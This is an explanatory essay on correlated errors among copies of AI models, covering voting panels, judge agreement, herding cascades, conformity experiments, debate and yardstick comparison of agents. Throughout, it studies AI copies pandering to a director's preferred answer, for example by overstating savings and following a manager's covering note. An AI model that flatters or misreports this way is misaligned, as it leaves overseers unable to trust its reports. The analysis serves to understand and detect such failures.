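Majority voting has lowered scores in tests that involved no pandering. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) examined how well models check the steps of mathematical solutions. On one altered version of the test, majority voting cut the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 76% to 32%, because the model consistently applied a wrong rule. Voting was more useful after training had taught a model a better rule. Qwen3-14B, for instance, located errors in the altered solutions best when training and voting were combined.

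*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that majority voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems. Its own experiments showed that when a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers match more often. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer and cut the number of problems on which these matching errors matter by a factor of 2.7. Giving more weight to runs in which the model seemed more confident did not clearly beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test.

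### How correlated AI panels are

The correlation of 0.6 in the worked example was assumed. In 2026, several research groups measured the correlation for panels of AI judges, which are models that label or compare pieces of text.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people who labelled the same pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

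The unanimous verdicts are most relevant to the director with her twenty recommendations. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people, by drawing simulated panels of ten from the pooled human labels. On the study's three question sets, the result was between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because those same people's majority vote defined the correct answers. Still, the result suggests that ten people also provide far fewer than ten independent votes.

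Much larger panels do little better. Li and colleagues put 32 models through the same kind of test and found that they were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes when the aim was to reproduce people's most popular answer. When the aim was to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer, the models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* used ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, to pick the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The lower correlation didn't make the panel accurate. Its majority was right on 60% of a subset of 400 comparisons, a figure that is low partly because the study counted ties as errors.

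*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an office of copies with different instructions. The Amazon team gave seven models three prompts each, creating 21 judges to check whether product listings supported claims about details such as a laptop stand's colour. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were worth 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts on the same model and 0.34 between different models. At a correlation of 0.53, twenty copies are worth 1.8 independent analysts, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.9.

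A panel with a small effective number can still be useful. Scarinci and colleagues found that all 21 judges together were right on 95.2% of products and the best single judge on 92.1%. These scores are probably a little high, because experts decided the correct label only where the panel disagreed with the original label. An expert who checked 400 of the other cases overturned 3% of them, but none of the 100 in which the panel had been unanimous. So unanimity was a much better sign of correctness here than in Kohli's test, perhaps because a product listing usually contains enough information to determine the label.

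These studies all measured shared error in general. The judges had no superior with a favourite answer, so the figures don't directly measure pandering, which would add to the shared error. Suppose the copies' own errors have a correlation of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 10, the director's errors are just as large but unrelated to theirs, and λ is 0.4. The correlation between the reports then rises to 0.67, and twenty copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent analysts instead of 1.8.

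### A claim that correlation hardly matters

Some developers of agent systems are much more optimistic. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) described a product of their company, Lyzr, that splits work into small tasks, gives each task to several agents and takes a vote. The aim is at most 3.4 errors per million tasks, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. They state that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can meet this standard even with an error correlation of about 0.99.

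That can't be right. At a correlation of 0.99, whenever one agent errs, any other agent errs 99% of the time, so a vote among them corrects almost nothing. The paper's own bound gives the same answer. It treats the agents as sharing a single fate with probability ρ and as independent otherwise:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × error of an independent majority + ρ × 0.05.

With ρ at 0.99, the bound is 4.95%, or 49,500 errors per million, which is almost the error rate of one agent. The mistake is in the formula for the highest tolerable correlation, which instead gives one minus that correlation, the required probability that the agents are independent.

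Even with fully independent errors, eleven agents would miss the standard, at about 5.8 errors per million, and another theorem in the paper requires 13. With 13 agents, the bound meets the standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and at 0.08 the bound allows 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower because the bound covers the worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the rate meets the standard. Patel and colleagues concede that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

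### How much mixing models helps

The usual remedy for correlated errors is to use models from different developers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared this with repeated runs of one model. The error correlation, averaged over five tests, was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one developer and 0.47 between models from different developers. Under the effective-number formula, 32 runs of one model count as 1.4 independent answers, and four models from different developers count as 1.7.

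The difference in accuracy was sometimes much larger than those figures suggest. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, the majority answer from 32 runs of Qwen3-235B was right 43.3% of the time, while a panel of four models that answered once each was right 70.0% of the time.

Part of that gain came from better models. The panel's score rose to 77% without Qwen and fell to 50% without Claude or Kimi. Liu therefore also compared mixed panels with repeated runs of each of the same four models, averaged over the four, so that the average member was equally accurate in both. Mixing still added between 12.5 and 16.7 percentage points on the 2024 problems. But on the 2025 competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The large gain appeared only in one competition of 30 problems,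 which is weak evidence that mixing models helps that much in general.

Models from different developers can also share a misconception. All four of Liu's models gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 198 science questions, though two of those turned out to be grading errors. In one of the other four, every model gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the correct answer was per gram, so a vote among them could not have exposed the mistake.

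A director who mixes models will naturally pick the most accurate ones, and these tend to make the most similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

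*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, and a panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 judges. On one test, this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, but on a second test the mixed panel did better. The effective number of judges measures how much independent evidence a panel contains, and adding members that are often wrong can raise it.

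A director who can identify the best model may have no reason to run a panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. In competition mathematics, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting a second model overrule a weak model's majority answer could improve the weak model's results, but the experiments didn't establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

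Choosing a panel's members or their weights carefully does better than counting votes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. Douven asked 15 models for the probability of various events and fitted a weight for each model on 160 questions with known outcomes. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination beat every single model and every plain average. Kohli had less success with weights, as the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. All these methods need many questions with known answers, which a director who builds a factory once a decade doesn't have.

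Mixing models can help the director detect pandering, but averaging their estimates does not cancel it. The models all read the same covering note, so they all lean toward the director's view, though by different amounts. The difference can be very large, as it was between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick in the test by Nogueira and colleagues. A panel with ten copies of each would pander roughly as much as the average of the two. If the director knows which model panders less, she does better to use it for all twenty desks. If she doesn't know, a mixed panel restores some of the variety of a human staff, because a gap between the two groups' estimates may be a sign of pandering. The gap could also come from different views about building costs. To tell which, she can withhold the note from half the copies of each model and check whether the gap is smaller among them.

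## Herding and information cascades among copies

So far the director's analysts have worked apart. In most offices they would see one another's conclusions, and an analyst who hears that two colleagues support the factory has good reason to give their view some weight. In 1992 economists showed how this can lead a whole group to the wrong answer. Abhijit Banerjee described it as herding in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, each person ignores his own information and copies the people who went before, because their choices are his best guide to the right answer.

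### Analysts in a queue

Suppose the second factory is equally likely to make or lose money, and twenty analysts recommend for or against it one after another. Each has a private finding that points the right way 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each sees the earlier recommendations but not the findings behind them. An analyst whose evidence is evenly balanced follows his own finding, as in the simple version of the model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field.

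The first analyst recommends whatever his finding supports. If the second analyst's finding conflicts with that recommendation, the two findings cancel and he follows his own. The first two recommendations therefore reveal both findings. If both were for building, the third analyst knows of two favourable findings, which his own cannot outweigh, so he recommends building regardless of what he found. The fourth analyst learns nothing from that recommendation, so he and everyone after him do the same. If the first two analysts disagree, their findings cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

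Both analysts in a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Any other pair leaves the matter open for the next two, so the probability that the group settles on the right answer is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84.

The queue's 84% accuracy is better than one analyst's 70%. But if the twenty analysts had worked separately and voted, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. In the queue, only three or four findings on average affect the outcome. The 84% depends on what undecided analysts do. In the original 1992 version they toss a coin, which makes their recommendations less informative and lowers the figure to about 75%.

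### Copies in the queue

If the twenty analysts are copies that have read the same file, they have only one independent finding among them, apart from variation due to random sampling. They agree immediately and are right 70% of the time. The director sees the same matching recommendations as in a cascade, though this isn't strictly one because no copy sets aside its own evidence.

If each copy has a different file and weighs it honestly, the group is right 84% of the time, just as a group of people would be. A shared bias toward the director's preferred answer changes that rate. The bias is easiest to measure in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. A finding that is right 70% of the time contributes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose every copy adds a fixed amount to its log-odds in favour of the factory because the director wants the factory.

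If that amount is more than 0.85, every copy, starting with the first, recommends building any factory the director likes, even when its own finding is unfavourable. Agreement among all twenty therefore carries no information, whereas an ordinary cascade rests on two honest findings.

A bias of 0.85 in log-odds raises a 50% probability to 70%. The pandering scores that Botas and colleagues measured give a rough idea of whether real models have a bias this large. If the director sounds 95% sure, a score of about 29 corresponds to a bias of 0.85, and scores on assigned tasks went as high as 70. Copies with strong evidence are harder to sway, because a finding that is right 90% of the time adds 2.2 to the log-odds.

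A smaller bias also raises the share of bad factories the group approves, from 16% to 38%, because it settles every tie in the director's favour. One favourable recommendation is then enough to start a cascade for the factory, while a cascade against it takes two unfavourable ones in a row.

| How the twenty analysts work | Right overall | Bad factories approved |
|---|---|---|
| In a queue, different findings, no bias | 84% | 16% |
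| In a queue, different findings, shared bias below 0.85 | 75% | 38% |
| Same finding, no bias | 70% | 30% |
| Different findings, shared bias above 0.85 | 50% | 100% |
| Apart, different findings, bias below 0.85 or none, majority vote | 97% | 3% |

The last row shows that a copy with a weak bias still follows its own finding on a yes/no question if it can't see the others' answers, so a vote among separated copies gives the director all of their findings. But if the bias is stronger than a typical finding, separating the copies makes no difference.

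The director could let the copies see one another's findings rather than their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see their predecessors' evidence, a long enough run of contrary findings changes the group's decision. Copies can share their whole file and notes, which few human analysts would have time to read.

### What it takes to break the agreement

Ordinary cascades are fragile because the evidence behind one is worth only two findings, or 1.7 in log-odds, however many analysts have joined it. Suppose a newspaper report appears that is worth one finding against the factory. The next analyst whose own finding is unfavourable is now undecided, so he follows that finding and recommends against building. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions and political loyalties can collapse after a small shock. They suggested that the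 rapid spread of the rejection of communism from Poland across Eastern Europe might be an example.

They contrasted cascades with conformity that rests on punishment of dissenters or on a simple preference for fitting in. Small shocks don't break conformity of this kind. Agreement that comes from a shared bias can be just as rigid, because nothing keeps the bias near the borderline where a little evidence would tip the balance. If the bias is worth 3 in log-odds, a copy with an unfavourable finding keeps recommending the factory until the public evidence alone would make an unbiased reader about 90% sure that it would lose money. (If the bias is only slightly stronger than one finding, weak evidence is enough.)

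A change in the director's wishes would take effect much faster. If she signals that she no longer likes the plan, the bias reverses, and all twenty copies may oppose the factory that same afternoon without having learned anything new about it.

### Agreeing in order to look able

People also follow one another to protect their reputations, which David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows who is which, including the managers themselves. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because their information partly reflects the truth. The others' information is only noise, so they agree no more often than chance, which makes agreement look like a sign of ability.

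For example, suppose that half of all analysts are able, that able analysts all reach the same finding, and that the other analysts' findings are coin tosses. If everyone reports honestly, an analyst who agrees with the colleague who reported before him has a 60% chance of being able, and one who disagrees has a 33% chance. He therefore has a reason to agree whatever he found. Once the director understands this, his agreement no longer impresses her, but disagreeing may still count against him. Agreement also protects him if the factory fails, since the same evidence could have misled two able people.

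This motive disappears when everyone knows that the analysts are copies of one model. They all have the same ability, so an analyst cannot appear more capable than the others by agreeing with a colleague. Their agreement also does little for the model's reputation, because copies of a poor model agree with one another too. Anthropic observes that agents start with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

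A copy may still conform without such a motive. The small models that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested often did so when their peers agreed on a wrong answer.

### Conformity against the model's own preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly copies follow a majority. They gave groups of agents on one model a choice between two opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and stated which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and agents did not remember their own earlier choices. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula:

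log-odds of choosing A = 2β(m + h).

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own preference for A.

If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members like less. For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, a preference about as strong as one finding in the factory example. But if the group starts unanimous for B, the formula implies that it settles with about 94% of agents still supporting B. With this β, the group could escape only if h were above 0.27.

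More than 60% of the opinion pairs tested for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where a group can get stuck, as did about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the less preferred side, the formula distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that returned. They also added agents that never changed their view. In one test with Gemma, 35 of these agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

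So when twenty copies agree, their agreement may not reflect what each would have said alone. If the first few reports favour the director's plan, or if a manager agent keeps repeating her view, the other copies may come to agree and keep agreeing after the pressure ends. However, the agents studied had no evidence to consider, and most of the models were small. De Marzo and colleagues also ran the Gemini and GPT models with reasoning off or at its minimum.

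Group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents running on the same model meet in random pairs and each choose one of two words. They gain points if their words match, lose points if they don't, and remember their last five meetings. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly.

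Larger groups make more predictable choices. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of a hundred 98.1%, and groups of a thousand practically always. A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the outcome depends on how the model responds to its recent experience.

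That response can even overturn an agent's initial preference. Llama initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, yet two converged on one word and two on the other. Testing a single copy before it interacted with others would have missed both results. However, the agents' task was to match, so their agreement was a success at the task, not an error of judgement.

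### Early choices that persist

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that had nothing to gain by agreeing. Its design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets chose among the same unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing the others' choices. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and eight of those groups also saw the most popular songs listed first.

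The agents that worked independently produced stable rankings, and random halves of the group nearly agreed. Once agents could see the counts, groups running the same model diverged. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first thirty agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the independent group did. Popularity differed from the independent results about four times as much as it had among people, and about nine times as much when the list was in random order.

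The human groups also tended to correct themselves, with later choices matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 markets. Among the AI groups with ordered lists, the average change in this match was close to zero. Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had slightly less variation between groups than people did under the ordered list. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four.

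Large groups became predictable in Flint and colleagues' word-game simulations but not in the music experiment, probably because the word-game agents kept meeting and could revise their choices, so early accidents mattered less over time. Each music agent acted once, and its recommendations stayed in the count for everyone who followed. An organization in which each copy adds its verdict to a running record is more like the music experiment.

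One advantage of copies over people is that an organization can measure how they herd before employing them. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. They also questioned single agents 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number who had shared the post. The single agents' answers predicted how far each post would spread through the networks and how many initial sharers it needed to take off.

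The prediction worked only if the single agent's situation matched its place in the network. An agent with ten contacts almost never shared a post that two of them had shared. When twenty of an agent's hundred contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it too was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The study used one small model, and its agents considered only the post and the count. A director's copies would have long files and varied instructions, so there would be much more to measure.

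### When each copy holds part of the evidence

Letting analysts talk should help most when each of them knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling the facts they hold individually. In one example, a town must evacuate over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails. One of the four members also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that together rule out the tunnel. The right choice is to drive up the hill, but no member has enough information to work this out alone.

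Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts led them toward the wrong answer. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

The evacuation example comes from Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts, and larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others might know. On three of the tasks, human groups raised their accuracy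 from 12.5% to 38.5% by talking, while groups of GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%. With all the facts from the start, the people reached 60.4% and the agents 73.3%.

People are also poor at this, and the best model's groups have become good at it. With copies, the director can also do what a human office often can't and give all twenty files to one copy, as long as they fit in its context and confidentiality rules don't require keeping them apart. Splitting the evidence among copies and relying on discussion to bring it back together makes sense mainly when there is too much for one copy to read.

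Discussion may not help even when every copy sees the same question. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten agents running on one model answer hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds. In the debating teams, agents read each other's answers and reasoning before revising their own. In the comparison teams, each agent reviewed only its own work. Both kinds of team finished with a vote.

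| Model and questions | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mixed subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than working alone in every row, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. It also used two to three times as much text. Debate usually made the agents agree more without making them more accurate. On the mixed subjects, an average of 90.1% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after working alone. In mathematics, however, Ministral's agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the others' work, and they ended up agreeing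 less.

All three models were small, and the teams had no assigned roles. Larger models did somewhat better in Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. On a broad test of knowledge, three debating copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1%, against 66.5% for one copy. Replacing one of the three with a Llama model raised the score only to 73.0%. Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable they told the agents to be. Debates went worst when every agent was told to be highly agreeable and best when some were told to hold their ground. A director could likewise tell a few copies to resist the majority, though this would not correct a mistake that the dissenters share.

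### Whether the tests create the herding

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, argues that the design of such experiments often produces the result. Six recent models, shown only the instructions, identified what a simulation was testing in 65.2% of cases. Some instructions also told agents how to behave. In one study of fake news, they told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that line, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

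The auditors also repeated an earlier herding experiment. The original gave an agent a multiple-choice question and a count of how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the agent joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' views from what they wrote. Agents changed their answers significantly less often, and in some conditions the herding disappeared. The auditors argue that a bare count resembles a famous psychology experiment, and that a model that recognizes the experiment may act out the expected result.

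This objection applies most directly to the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, in which agents saw a list of opinions without reasons. It is weaker against the music experiment, where earlier agents had produced the counts, though the counts were still only numbers. Flint and colleagues had agents explain their choices in one version and found that larger groups still became more predictable. In the hidden-profile and debate experiments, agents exchanged reasons in ordinary language and still did badly, although hidden profiles are a classic test that a model might recognize.

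The audit mainly assesses whether these simulations reveal anything about human society. It therefore treats identical weights as a flaw, because agents that share them converge in ways that a varied human population would not. A study of an organization staffed with copies should measure that convergence. A bare count is also realistic in such an organization, since a manager agent could easily tell the twentieth analyst that seventeen of its nineteen colleagues support the factory. If the auditors are right, passing on the colleagues' reasons without the tally would weaken the majority's influence.

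## Judging copies by comparison with one another

An employer can rarely tell from one worker's results whether he worked well or was lucky. Suppose the director's company runs five similar warehouses, each with its own buyer, and one buyer reports that he saved $80,000 this quarter. If steel prices fell, he may have done little to produce the savings, and if the other four each saved $110,000, he probably did poorly. Yardstick comparison means judging or paying an agent by how its results compare with those of similar agents. Economists developed the theory for people and firms, and it works differently when the workers are copies.

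### Luck that everyone shares

Bengt Holmström worked out when such comparisons help. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that pay should depend on whatever is informative about the agent's choice of action and on nothing else. The other buyers' savings help the director estimate how much the fall in steel prices saved, though they aren't direct evidence of how hard one buyer worked. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981) concluded that "Competition per se is worthless" and that relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information of this kind.

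*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) applied the idea to regulated monopolies. A water company has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator lowers its price whenever its costs fall. If the price depends instead on the costs of identical companies elsewhere, the company keeps what it saves, and in equilibrium every company makes the socially efficient cost reductions. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the US government's health insurer for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

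*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) studies contests in which the best performer wins a fixed prize, such as a promotion, however narrow the margin. In its basic model, each contestant's luck is independent. It then adds an error that affects all contestants alike, which cancels out when the employer ranks them. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) includes shared luck from the start. It finds that without shared luck, an employer of risk-averse workers should pay each worker for his own output, because a rival's result only adds noise. If the shared luck varies enough, the tournament is better.

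These models don't require workers' results to be independent, and comparison is useful because the results share some luck. Suppose the shared luck has a standard deviation of $30,000 and each buyer's own luck has one of $5,000. A buyer's savings alone are then typically off by $30,400 as a measure of his work, while his savings minus the average of the other four buyers' savings are off by $5,600. If the shared luck had a standard deviation of only $2,000, his savings alone would be off by $5,400, making them slightly more accurate than the comparison.

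The models don't require workers to differ. Shleifer's firms are identical in the simplest version, and Green and Stokey's workers start out identical apart from what they know about the shared luck. Using copies therefore doesn't by itself violate the models' assumptions, but it creates a problem because copies share a bias as well as luck.

### Subtracting the average

Now put copies of one model in the five warehouses. Each reports its own savings, and because the director likes large savings, every copy counts $20,000 of doubtful items. Each report has four parts:

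report = effort + common luck + shared bias + individual noise.

Effort here means the quality of the copy's work. The common luck and the shared bias are the same in every report, so they are also in the group's average, and subtracting the average removes both:

report − average = (effort − average effort) + (noise − average noise).

All five copies in the table did equally good work, worth $50,000, and cheap steel added $30,000, so their true savings differ only because of individual noise. The table also includes five people who saved the same amounts as the copies but overstated their savings by between $0 (at warehouse A) and $40,000 (at warehouse E). All figures in the table are in thousands of dollars.

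| Warehouse | True saving | Copy's report | Copy minus average | Person's report | Person minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 106 | +6 | 86 | −14 |
| B | 82 | 102 | +2 | 92 | −8 |
| C | 79 | 99 | −1 | 99 | −1 |
| D | 77 | 97 | −3 | 107 | +7 |
| E | 76 | 96 | −4 | 116 | +16 |
| Average | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The copies' differences from the average would be the same whether each had overstated by nothing or by $50,000. The director sees an average of $100,000, but she can't tell whether steel prices added $30,000 and exaggeration $20,000, or steel prices added the whole $50,000.

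The people mislead her by the same total as the copies, and their ranking is worse, with the biggest exaggerator first and the honest buyer, who saved the most, last. But she has more reason to investigate the people's figures, because they differ by $30,000 between similar warehouses, and the honest buyer has every reason to question that gap. The copies' reports differ by only $10,000 and look consistent.

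Lazear and Rosen counted this cancellation as an advantage of contests. They gave the example of a supervisor whose bias affects all workers' assessments similarly, as a mechanical counter that runs too fast would. Workers who dislike risk prefer pay that doesn't depend on such errors. The copies' bias does no harm if the director only wants to share out a bonus fairly, but it matters when she uses the reports to decide how much the company can spend, or whether the buying agents are worth what they cost.

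Firms under yardstick regulation could get the same result by agreeing to inflate their costs. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that face such a regulator repeatedly. They found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth, since the reward tempts each firm to break the agreement. Copies with a shared bias have no agreement to break, because they would overstate by the same amount even if none knew the others existed.

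### What a ranking of copies measures

When two contestants are identical, as in Lazear and Rosen's basic model, chance alone decides the winner. The prize still makes people work hard before the result is known, because each would lose more often if he didn't. A copy has no ambition to win a prize, so the contest usually produces only a random winner. The copy at warehouse A came first because of its random sampling, an easier set of suppliers or something useful in its files.

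Ranking people also helps an employer decide whom to keep. Suppose ability and luck each vary among human buyers with a standard deviation of $10,000 a quarter. The worst of five buyers will typically finish about $16,000 below average, and half of that shortfall reflects lower ability. If the director replaces him with an average newcomer, she can expect to gain about $8,000 a quarter.

The worst of five copies will typically finish about $12,000 below average, and all of that gap is noise because the copies don't differ in ability. Its expected savings next quarter are the same as every other copy's, so replacing it with another copy gains nothing. The exception is a copy whose accumulated notes have made its decisions worse, and the remedy for that is to replace the notes with a clean file.

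### Comparing instructions instead of workers

The same uniformity makes copies very good subjects for experiments. If two human buyers who get a new checklist outperform the other three, they may just be better buyers. If the director gives the checklist to half of a large group of copies, differences in ability can't explain the result. With the standard deviations above, she needs half as many copies as people for the same precision. She can also run the same case with and without the checklist, because a fresh copy doesn't remember the first attempt.

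Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in twelve hours. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt, which made little difference. Groups of 80 agents on two older models submitted 876 sets of changes to the shared code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but completed few of them, while groups on newer models completed most of theirs.

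All three prompts also produced games that were too fast for a person to play and had baffling interfaces. Comparing the prompts could not have revealed these faults, because all three shared them. Someone had to judge the games by a standard from outside the experiment.

Such tests can also select for pandering if the score is the director's approval. Comparing two groups of copies cancels only the bias they share. If one set of instructions leads copies to overstate savings by $20,000 and another by $30,000, the second will look $10,000 better if the actual savings are equal.

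### Paying for agreement

Yardstick comparison needs results to compare, and those may take years to arrive. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a way to pay for honest reports when nobody can check them. Each reporter's pay depends on how well his report predicts someone else's. In the simplest version, he earns a bonus if the two reports match.

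Suppose again that the factory is equally likely to make or lose money and that each analyst's independent finding is right 70% of the time. An analyst with a favourable finding knows that a colleague's finding is also favourable with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If the colleague reports honestly, the analyst earns the bonus 58% of the time by doing the same and 42% of the time by reporting the opposite, so honesty is the better choice when the others are honest. But if all the analysts recommend every factory, they all earn the bonus every time.

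A common refinement takes the rate at which reports on the same project agree and subtracts the rate at which reports on unrelated projects agree. Analysts who always recommend building then earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest ones earn 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. This removes the reward for saying yes to everything, but not the reward for following the director's wishes, which vary from project to project. Suppose she likes half of the projects, regardless of their merits, and all the copies echo her. Their reports always match on the same project and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about six times as much as honest analysts. A single honest copy among them would match its peers half the time on both the same project and different ones, and so earn nothing.

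People who had all read the director's covering note could earn just as much by echoing it, and the scheme gives them a reason to, but they would have to realize this and expect their colleagues to do the same. Copies with a strong shared bias give matching reports even without the scheme. Withholding the note removes that signal, but the scheme would still reward any other error the copies share, such as a habit of underestimating building costs on certain kinds of project.

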